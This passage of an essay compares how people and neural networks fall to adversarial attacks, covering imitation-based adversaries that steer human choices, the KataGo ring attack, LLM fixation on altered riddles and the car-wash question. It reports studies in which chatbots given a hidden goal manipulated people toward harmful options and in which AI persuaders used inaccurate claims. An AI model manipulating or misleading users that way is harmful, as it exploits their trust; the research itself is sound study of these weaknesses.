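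The researchers began with records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They trained a small recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, to predict each person's next choice from their previous choices and rewards. Then they froze this imitation and trained an adversary against it. The adversary controlled what the imitation was shown or given in each round, and learned by trial and error which sequences produced the target behaviour. It could train on the imitation hundreds of thousands of times, which would be impossible with people. The researchers then ran the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the imitation tracked each person's choices and passed its memory to the adversary, so the adversary could adapt to the individual.

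In the simplest task, people chose repeatedly between two squares. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it timed them to make people prefer one square, the target. The researchers built the imitation from 484 people's records and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time.

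The adversary did this mainly by hiding the other square's rewards. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose the target, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. Once a person was choosing the target regularly, it rewarded them only occasionally and kept the remaining rewards for when they began to switch away.

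This attack depended on a good model of the victim. The researchers trained another adversary against a simple learning program that keeps a running estimate of each square's value. That adversary got the program to choose the target 73% of the time, but its success rate was only 58% against the model that imitates people. The adversary trained for people succeeded even less often against the simple program, at 55%. By contrast, a person who has learned the ring attack can use it against many Go programs.

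The second task tested self-control. In each of 350 rounds, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the person during the test. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people's attention tends to slip, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert to them. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, about a quarter more than the 9.5 made when the order was random.

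The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could hand any part of them to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to give back. If the person handed over 10 units, the partner received 30, and returning 10 left both with 20.

One version of the adversary was built to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, even when the person had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The method can also steer people towards fairer outcomes. Against 155 people, a version built to equalise both players' earnings left a smaller gap than either the random partner or the first version.

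The greedy partner is the clearest case of harm, because people gave money to a partner who was going to keep it. In the task with squares, people who followed the rewards they could see were behaving sensibly, and neither square was worse overall. All the participants were online workers who earned 40 cents plus small bonuses for a short task. They met the adversary once, so the experiments can't show whether the same trick would work on them again.

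However, the method is a partial substitute for the frozen victim available to attackers of Go programs. It works only as well as the imitation predicts people in the unusual situations that the adversary creates. The adversary got the imitation to choose the target square 76% of the time, six percentage points more than with people. Dezfouli and colleagues think this may partly be because the two groups of people differed, but they also warn that an adversary may push the imitation into situations where it predicts people badly. The method could also be used for defence. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues use even smaller imitations, with four internal units, to look for reward schedules that covertly steer people.

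### Advisers with a hidden goal

An attacker has many more options in a conversation than in a choice between two squares. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to rate four options in each of several imaginary situations, talk to a chatbot, and rate the options again. Some participants chose a product, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. In each situation, one option was best for the participant and the other three were harmful.

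One group spoke to a neutral adviser meant to help them. A second group's adviser had a hidden instruction to push a harmful option, and a third group's adviser had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Adviser | Product choices: switched to harmful | Product choices: switched to best | Emotional problems: switched to harmful | Emotional problems: switched to best |
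|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's summary gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on harmful product choices, which doesn't change the picture much.)

The list of tactics made no measurable difference to how often people switched. A chatbot with a harmful goal apparently doesn't need such a list to pursue it. Most participants found the manipulative advisers helpful. In the product choices, 13% of those with the plain manipulative adviser and 29% of those whose adviser also had the tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one.

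This is a serious failure, and an opponent caused it on purpose. But the choices were imaginary, so people lost nothing by trusting a bad adviser, and they had little reason or opportunity to check what it told them. The experiment also did not test whether people misled once would trust the adviser again.

### Better persuaders than the experts

Chatbots can be very persuasive without hidden goals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

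The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved them another 4.6 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The tool did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

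When the AI had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before each, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from around 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say, rather than from a quirk of human psychology that only a machine has discovered.

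The AI's advantage extended to small donations. Participants who could give away part of a £1 bonus donated about 21 pence more after talking to the AI than after an unrelated chat, compared with 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. But the effects faded over time. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

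The experts in this study did the persuading. The people whose minds changed were ordinary participants in online surveys, so the results provide little evidence about how easily a champion debater would change their own mind.

### When changing one's mind is reasonable

Persuasion experiments usually measure how far people move towards an assigned position, and they count the same movement as a success whether the position is right or wrong. But a person who changes their mind after hearing good evidence has not failed, so that change does not show an adversarial blind spot.

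*Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with AI weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that offered only relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by about 12 points on average, an effect not detectably different from the standard version's. Only the version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument was clearly less effective. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. People who respond to evidence, and less to persuasion without it, are doing roughly what they should.

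How much a listener should change their mind also depends on how the speaker chose the evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, then hears a fact that would be three times as likely to turn up if the proposal were good. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so the listener should now be 75% confident that it is good, provided the speaker would have reported an unfavourable fact just as readily. A speaker who searches a large pile of facts for favourable ones can find some whether the proposal is good or bad, so hearing one should leave the listener close to 50%. A listener who thinks this speaker is impartial will give the fact too much weight, which helps the speaker persuade them.

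Warnings should therefore help in some cases, and they seem to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British political issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each, whereas a label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some protection. The warning in the conspiracy experiment may have made no difference because the facts were strong enough to persuade people even when they were suspicious.

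Hackenburg and colleagues do report what looks more like a real weakness. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had been making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. A persuader could exploit this repeatedly by filling a conversation with false claims that the listener has no time to check. The researchers also cite experiments in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. At least some of those people must have ended up further from the truth, but we can't identify them by measuring how far their views moved.

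## Do AI models get stuck on familiar solutions?

AI language models do get stuck on familiar solutions. These models, which chatbots are built on, are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. If someone changes a well-known problem so that the usual answer becomes wrong, a model may give the usual answer anyway. The best models of early 2026 rarely do this on simple everyday questions, but researchers who look for questions that mislead these models still find many.

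### One number changed

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one easy with a small edit. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The 45 chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the colour counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Raising a count by 2 changes its remainder on division by 3 in the same way as lowering it by 1, so every meeting shifts all three remainders by the same step. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. But if all the chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and all three remainders would be 0.

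The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, every pair turns maroon, and all 47 are the same colour. A model that repeats the famous proof wrongly answers "no". Malek and colleagues found that models which did well on the original puzzles tended to fail the easier versions, often by reusing steps from the harder solution. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues found the same in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), using 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. People did better than the models on the altered versions.

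A model may get an easy puzzle wrong because it can't solve the problem in any form, rather than because it remembers the famous version. To separate these causes, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of their easy puzzles while keeping the logic. For example, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet a rival. Every model did better on the reworded puzzles, so memory of the originals caused at least some of the errors. The rewording removed the cue for the familiar idea, as moving the bishop did in the chess experiments.

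The altered riddles differ from the chess problem because their usual answer is wrong, whereas the smothered mate still wins the game. The riddles therefore show a set effect but not the Einstellung effect in the strict sense, although AI researchers call both Einstellung. The closest human counterpart to the riddles is the last of Luchins's water-jar problems, in which the practised method gave the wrong amount.

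### Quiz walls, sums and patients

The first researchers to look for this effect in language models used the British television quiz *Only Connect*. Contestants sort 16 clues into four groups, and the setters include clues that misleadingly seem to belong together. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, but Castro belongs with Chelsea, Canal Street and Darlinghurst, which are all gay neighbourhoods. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 did much worse than expert human players, and that showing it more solved puzzles didn't help. They tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

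Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like the water jars in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which, like the jar problems, can be solved by a long method or a shorter one, in this case cancelling the sevens. If models form mental sets as people do, practice on sums that require the long method should make them worse at sums with a shortcut. In six comparisons across three models, accuracy rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The number of steps did not change.

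Haq and colleagues still conclude that the models have mental sets, because models took three steps instead of one when told to reason step by step. But taking more steps is just following that instruction. The experiment gives no good evidence of a mental set, though six problems per condition may be too few to detect a small one.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions that suggest a familiar answer and then rule it out. One describes a patient who takes a blood-thinning drug, which can cause bleeding in the brain, but who has no brain. GPT-4o still treated a brain bleed as possible. Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%.

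The questions in Kim and colleagues' test have no matching versions without the misleading cue, so the scores mix fixation with other errors. For example, o1 made up a device rather than falling back on a familiar solution when it recommended measuring the blood pressure of a patient with an amputated limb on the forehead, using a special cuff that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that their test measures the Einstellung effect in particular. The physicians also found the test hard, and most of them got 20 of the questions wrong.

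*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did use matched versions, with 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The second description in each pair replaces the key evidence so that a competing disease becomes the right diagnosis. After getting the first case right, GPT-5 gave the same, now incorrect, diagnosis for the second 52% of the time, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports no physicians' scores for comparison.

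These rates are hard to interpret, because the models were not very good at the first cases either. GPT-5 got 54% of them right. A program that tossed a coin between the two diseases would get 50% of the first cases right and repeat the old diagnosis in 50% of the second ones, almost the same as GPT-5. Chen and colleagues also chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable. So a model may repeat its diagnosis because it can't tell the diseases apart, rather than because of a strong habit. Testing the second disease in a description that doesn't resemble the first would help to separate these explanations, as the football fans did for the chameleons.

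### Does more thinking help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. This helps them a great deal with hard mathematics, but Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that it often makes them worse at noticing a changed condition in a familiar problem. The team altered famous puzzles and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows the share of correct answers from four models that can run with or without the long working.

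| Model | Puzzles, without long working | Puzzles, with it | Competition problems, without it | Competition problems, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |

The two Qwen models did much worse when they reasoned at length, but the effect was smaller or absent in Gemini, and the differences of four to six points on the competition problems are within the margin of error. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found neither harm nor benefit from long reasoning on altered primary-school problems. Many models lost more than half their accuracy when the problems were altered.

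In one of the altered puzzles, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never grows. Some reasoning models read "permanently" as "temporarily" and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. Other models treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

A model can reasonably suspect a mistake in an altered problem, since a person who receives a near copy of a famous riddle may also think that the sender has misremembered it. To test whether this suspicion explains the failures, Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the question contained no errors and that it must follow the conditions as written. Its accuracy on the altered competition problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, so suspicion explains some of the failures but probably not most of them. Long working sometimes leads the model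 back to a familiar solution, but the model also needs it to solve hard problems. Cutting it short helped more than the instructions did, raising accuracy on the altered problems to 51%, but reduced accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

### The car wash

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots in the original post said to walk, which would leave the car at home. They were misled by the rule of thumb that people should walk short distances, not by a famous riddle.

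Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model can get this question right by always choosing to drive. So they wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the sensible answer, such as replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. On this test, the older failure was almost absent from the five best of the ten models, which overlooked the hidden requirement at most 4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never overlooked it.

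Most of these five models' remaining errors were of the opposite kind. They chose the more cautious action when it wasn't needed in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 10% for human raters. Counting both kinds of error, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than the raters. The raters' score is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. Some models also still make errors like the original one. In a broader set of questions, GPT-5.4 was right only 61% of the time when the hidden requirement was that something, such as the car, had to be at the destination.

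Models do much worse on questions that researchers chose because models fail them. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote requests with an impossible premise and plenty of numbers to prompt a calculation, such as one about using a lighter 50 metres under water. They had a strong model attempt each request. If it identified the impossibility, another model rewrote the request to hide it better, and the researchers kept the versions that caused failures.

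Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go ahead in 55% of the 1,145 requests, and GPT-5.5 did so in 46%. Each model did the task without objecting in just under a third of requests. In nearly all the rest, the models pointed out the problem but did the task anyway, which may be due more to a tendency to comply than to fixation on a familiar solution.

These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They are closer to a worst case, because the researchers searched for failures much as the Go adversary did. The results therefore don't contradict the low error rates on the paired questions. This search was simpler than the attack on KataGo, since it only required models to answer and rewrite questions. Stronger models have come out since, and they may do better on both tests.

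Small changes in how people use a model also affect its answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when instructed to reason in a structured way. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

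### Habits that form within a session

The altered riddles and the car wash problem test for habits that models acquired in training, much as a chess player acquires habits over years of study. Luchins created a habit in his subjects within a few minutes, and a model can also pick one up from earlier text in a conversation, without any change to its network. Haq and colleagues looked for this kind of habit and found little sign of it.

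Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, found clearer signs that models get stuck on familiar solutions. Models handled scheduling tasks for 90 turns with three groups of interchangeable software tools. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and which group that was changed without warning. The models could detect a change only from their tools' successes and failures. When the reliable group was one that had not worked early in the session, GPT-5.5 failed to try it in 18% of turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 36% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 61%. DeepSeek often settled on one group early and stayed with it to the end, while GPT-5.5 usually completed the task by calling several groups at once.

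Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek never overlooked the working group, but Gemini still did in 52% of turns, and a fourth model, MiMo, got worse. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently switch groups but did not do so reliably without the instruction.

People and models both show a looser form of this effect when they produce new ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked people and models to each propose ten fitness products, one at a time, and found that early ideas narrowed the later ones. Models produced more varied ideas when told to draft ten short titles, make the titles more different from each other, and only then write out the ideas.

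### The same effect, or only the same name?

In people, recognising a familiar pattern draws attention back to the part of the problem that suggested it. Something similar could happen in a language model because it generates each word based on the text so far. An opening that resembles a famous puzzle makes the famous solution more likely, and each familiar step makes the next more likely. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows part of this directly. Statements in a prompt become more likely to reappear in a model's output, even when they are false, though the effect is weaker in larger models.

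Jang and colleagues looked for the same drift in longer reasoning. They compared each paragraph of a model's working with the solutions to the original and altered problems. When a reasoning model got an altered problem wrong, its working grew more like the original solution as it went on. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since working that leads to the familiar wrong answer is bound to resemble the familiar solution.

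*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) proposes that a model's middle layers settle too early on one line of reasoning, which is closer to the human explanation. In a small model, Qwen3-8B, attention in those layers was more narrowly focused under the conditions that made the model more overconfident on problems with several solutions. But "attention" here means the weight a network gives to different parts of a text, so the resemblance to a chess player's gaze is partly a matter of vocabulary. The evidence also comes from a single model.

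Li and colleagues found a pattern that seems less like human fixation. They measured how strongly seven openly available models preferred walking to driving at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If $s(d)$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of walking at distance $d$, the results roughly follow

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee shop}}(d) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a negative number that hardly depends on distance. A model that fully understood the problem would say "drive" at any distance. Instead, the need to bring the car only reduced the models' preference for walking by a fixed amount. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The other, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking in the first place. Its score for a coffee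 shop 10 metres away was +0.9, and a shift of −2.5 was enough to bring it below zero.

People who overlook the car probably haven't thought of it, and once they do, the distance no longer matters. The chess players also failed to find the better idea. In these models, the need for the car affects the answer, but a strong habit can outweigh it. However, Li and colleagues measured only the models' preferences, not how their networks arrive at them, and nobody has run the same test on people.

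The shared name therefore reflects a shared cause only in a broad sense. Past experience makes both people and models favour certain answers, which helps with ordinary problems but misleads them on unusual ones. The evidence for a closer link is mostly that they behave similarly. The habits also differ in how long they last. A chess player who has seen the three-move mate in a diagram is unlikely to miss it there again, whereas a model that keeps no memory between conversations can fail the same altered riddle in every new conversation until its developer retrains it.

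## Are people and machines tested on equal terms?

Researchers have searched Go programs for weaknesses far more thoroughly than anyone has searched a person, which may explain part of the apparent gap in vulnerability between people and networks. Unequal testing could explain why nobody has found a human counterpart to the ring attack, but not why KataGo kept losing to rings after retraining.

### What equal access to a grandmaster would take

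The adversary that discovered the ring attack trained for about 2,200 GPU-days against fixed copies of KataGo. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it usually examined 600 positions before each move. If it was KataGo's turn in half of those positions and the adversary made 100 moves, a single game would involve about 30,000 queries to KataGo's network, each returning a probability for every possible move. A grandmaster who answered one query every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than ten days to answer that many.

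The grandmaster would also change during the attack. Nobody can reset his memory after each game, run a thousand copies of him or read his evaluation of every position. An attacker could ask him for evaluations, but people give poor accounts of their own thinking. For example, the chess players who said they were searching for a quicker mate kept looking at the squares involved in the mate they had already found.

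Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed what equal access to a person would mean. One imagined querying a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and doubted that the person who then played the winning moves would deserve the credit. Another thought this search was no different in principle from the computer preparation chess players already do. But ordinary preparation relies on games the opponent has already played, while a simulator would also show what he would do in positions he has never reached. No such simulator exists, so we don't know whether Carlsen has a weakness like KataGo's.

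Centuries of competitive play don't rule out such a weakness in people, because ordinary play didn't reveal the ring to KataGo's users either. Finding it took an automated search, and people have never faced one on that scale.

### The novice's games

The novice's wins against the ring adversary don't necessarily show that people lack this kind of weakness. According to *Human games*, the research team's collection of these games, the novice, Tony Wang, also won two games by more than 250 points each against the earlier adversary, which had tricked KataGo into passing. The team then put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

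But the adversary's search still predicted these people's replies using KataGo's network without search, so its attack was not tailored to any of them. KataGo is weaker without search, but still comparable to one of Europe's top 100 players. The adversary was therefore prepared for an opponent who played much better than Wang but misjudged rings.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the test, but predict that an accurate model of the human player would have made little difference. They point out that the attacks transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo. An adversary trained against an early version did badly against later ones. The finished adversary won every game against the newest version when that version played without search, but did badly against the early one.

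Their prediction is probably right, but it concerns an adversary that had already specialised in beating KataGo. They would have had to train an adversary against Tony Wang to find out whether he has blind spots. His wins show that the ring adversary plays weak Go and that its trick didn't work on him, but they don't rule out that another trick would.

### Performance and competence

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem when they study babies. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity that doesn't show in how they handle toys. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take the same care with machines to distinguish competence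 (what a system knows) from performance (what it does on a particular test). If a test hampers people and machines in different ways, a difference in their performance may not reflect a difference in competence.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues gave their networks a human limitation by adding an eye-like layer, and Zhou and Firestone gave people a machine limitation by making them choose from a network's labels.

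Experiments with cropped photographs show why a task may need adapting. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which the experimenters had chosen by testing people. The gradual decline seemed to show that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way, but when another team chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

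The Go results have the same problem. Researchers found the ring positions by attacking KataGo, so we should expect KataGo to do worse on them than players whom nobody attacked. A fair comparison would also include positions found by attacking people. The human-robust standard is also one-sided. A program fails it if a person could do better at some point, and every human player would fail the same test against KataGo.

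*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias called anthropofabulation, in which researchers score a machine or an animal against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Researchers who are surprised that a network missed an obvious answer may be comparing it with an alert expert in good conditions rather than with the radiologists who missed a gorilla.

Some differences remain when the conditions are fair. Firestone's example is a 2018 experiment by Kim, Ricci and Serre, who trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine did little or no better than chance. People needed six examples to learn one of these problems, which the best network hadn't learned after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and sharper eyesight didn't explain the difference.

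Even this may be true only of certain networks. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) concluded that visual reasoning might not require feedback connections, which these networks lacked. Some researchers had suggested that it does.

### Hearing a hidden command

A more sensitive test can also reveal abilities that an earlier one missed. One team had distorted voice commands so that a speech-recognition program could still identify them but no listener could write them down. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made clips by the same method and gave people easier tasks in five experiments with 100 people each.

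When people heard a clip played forwards and backwards, they picked the forwards version as speech 71% of the time. When a familiar phrase stopped before its last word, they chose the right ending from two options 68% of the time. They chose the right answer to spoken sums such as "six minus two" 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on each task. If people either understood a sum completely or guessed, they understood about three in ten of them, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

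The earlier test had therefore underestimated what people could hear. If anything, this suggests that people are harder to bypass, not that they have a blind spot, because someone who half-hears a hidden command may realise that their phone is under attack. The program that accepted the commands was an older statistical model rather than a neural network, so failures of this kind are not unique to neural networks.

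The distinction between competence and performance matters for understanding how people and machines work, but it matters less to an opponent. KataGo still loses the game even though its network represents the difference between a closed ring and a broken one somewhere in its activations.

### Illusions and stage magic

In another LessWrong discussion, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, one commenter doubted that people could easily learn a trick that reliably beats human experts. Another replied that people already learn to exploit one another's perception, since they can easily learn to present optical illusions and stage magicians are experts at deceiving an audience.

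Illusions are good evidence that people have systematic weaknesses that others can exploit repeatedly. They work on most people, and whoever presents one needs no access to the viewer's brain. Learning about an illusion often doesn't remove it. Two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but that person can say they are equal because they trust the ruler over their eyes. KataGo's search sometimes corrects its network's initial evaluation in the same way, but it often fails to with rings.

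Magic tricks keep working on new audiences, but people who see the same trick many times are more likely to work it out. Both examples show that people have exploitable weaknesses, but neither shows that these are as severe as KataGo's or that an expert can lose to a novice in the expert's own field.

### Is it unfair that people can learn?

A commenter in the same discussion thought memory was an important difference between people and Go programs. Human experts who lose to a trick will remember it or warn others, whereas a program will keep losing until somebody retrains it. If so, people's ability to learn during an attack is part of their defence, and a test that prevented learning would underestimate them.

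Freezing KataGo was convenient for the researchers, but it also reflects real use, since anyone who downloads a Go program can practise against a frozen copy. Comparing a frozen program with a person who can learn is therefore a fair test of how each does in practice, but not of whether neural networks are inherently more exploitable, because developers could let a network keep learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

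Learning can also create weaknesses. Luchins's practice problems gave people the habit that later misled them, and Dezfouli's adversary steered people by controlling the rewards they learned from.

People also have the advantage of being able to take advice. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell a novice how to stop the ring attack, whereas KataGo was still open to new variants after retraining. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the advice comes from people who have already worked out the right defence, while KataGo had to learn from examples. A fairer test would show novices some lost games without explaining them. David Wu's impression that people learn about rings from a few examples suggests that novices would do well, but he was not reporting an experiment.

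Still, the retraining results are the hardest to attribute to unequal testing. The retrained network had far more practice against ring attacks than any person has had, yet it lost to new versions of them. Attackers with better access to people might find human weaknesses that are equally hard to train away, but that would not change the finding about KataGo.

### Copies and individuals

An attacker who finds a flaw in one copy of a program can exploit every other copy. If 1,000 people run the same unpatched version of KataGo, the compute used for the original attack averages out to about 2.2 GPU-days per user. Someone who had to discover a separate trick for each of 1,000 people would have to repeat the full effort every time.

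However, separately trained programs can also share flaws. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu writes that he tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three misjudged them badly. People with similar training also share habits. One composed chess position misled every candidate master who saw it, and illusions work even on people with no common training.

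Copies of one program share all its flaws, including accidental ones. People and separately trained programs probably share mainly flaws that come from similar training or design. That would help explain why the ring adversary won 97% of its games against the network it had trained against but only a few percent against two others that also misjudged rings.

### How much thinking time?

Chess bots that start without some of their pieces show how much thinking time can affect results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares fast and slow games in which the bot started without a rook. In the fast games, with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2714. In the slow games, with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against much weaker opponents, who averaged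 2166. Its results correspond to a rating about 600 points higher in the fast games. The usual gap between these speeds is estimated at about 500 points, so people seem to need time even more than usual in these games.

Even a top player can lose badly in fast games. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a fast match 14–2 to a bot playing without a knight, and another 9.5–4.5 to a bot playing without a rook. A fair experiment therefore has to fix the thinking time.

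A long series against one bot also lets people adapt. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player rated over 2500 to win more games than they lost in 30 consecutive games. The bot gave up its queen for a knight. Comparing early and late games in such series would show whether people learn to play better against the bot.

### A matched experiment

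A fair test would apply the same attack to people and networks under the same conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* praises earlier comparisons that gave people and machines matched trials, recruited many participants and prevented them from simply memorising the test images. A Go experiment could recruit strong amateurs and train a group of networks separately, from different random starting points, so that the networks are not identical copies. The researchers would adjust each network's search until the two groups were equally strong in ordinary games. The test would then need four controls:

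- **Queries.** The attacker may ask each person or network for a move in 2,000 positions, and sees only the move. At 30 seconds a position, this would take a person about 17 hours, spread over several weeks.
- **Feedback.** People and networks see the moves and result of every game they play, but nobody explains the attack.
- **Adaptation.** Each victim plays 30 games against the attacker. People can think about their losses between games, and networks can train on theirs. No exact exchange rate exists between the two, so the researchers should try several amounts of training.
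- **Thinking time.** People get a fixed time for each move and networks a fixed number of visits. The researchers then repeat the test with more of both.

The result to compare is how much worse a victim does against the attacker than against ordinary opponents who are as strong as the attacker in general play:

$$D = s_{\text{ordinary}} - s_{\text{attack}}.$$

If a victim scores 90% against those ordinary opponents and 40% against the attacker, $D$ is 0.5. Subtracting the scores prevents a strong attacker from getting credit just for playing well. After the 30 games, the victims would also face a new variant of the attack.

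| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| $D$ is large and similar for people and networks, and stays so | Much of the apparent gap comes from unequal testing |
| $D$ is much larger for networks from the first game | Networks are easier to exploit even with equal access |
| $D$ starts out similar, then falls only for people | The main difference is in learning during an attack |
| Both learn to stop the first attack, but only networks lose to the variant | People learn a more general defence |
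| $D$ is near zero for both | The attacker had too little access to find a weakness |

The last result is quite likely. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the first version of the original adversary that could beat KataGo at a single visit took 164 GPU-days to train, so 2,000 answers may be far too few. An attacker could get further by training against imitations of the victims, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. For chess, an attacker could use the program described in *Maia-2* (2024), which learned from 169 million online games.

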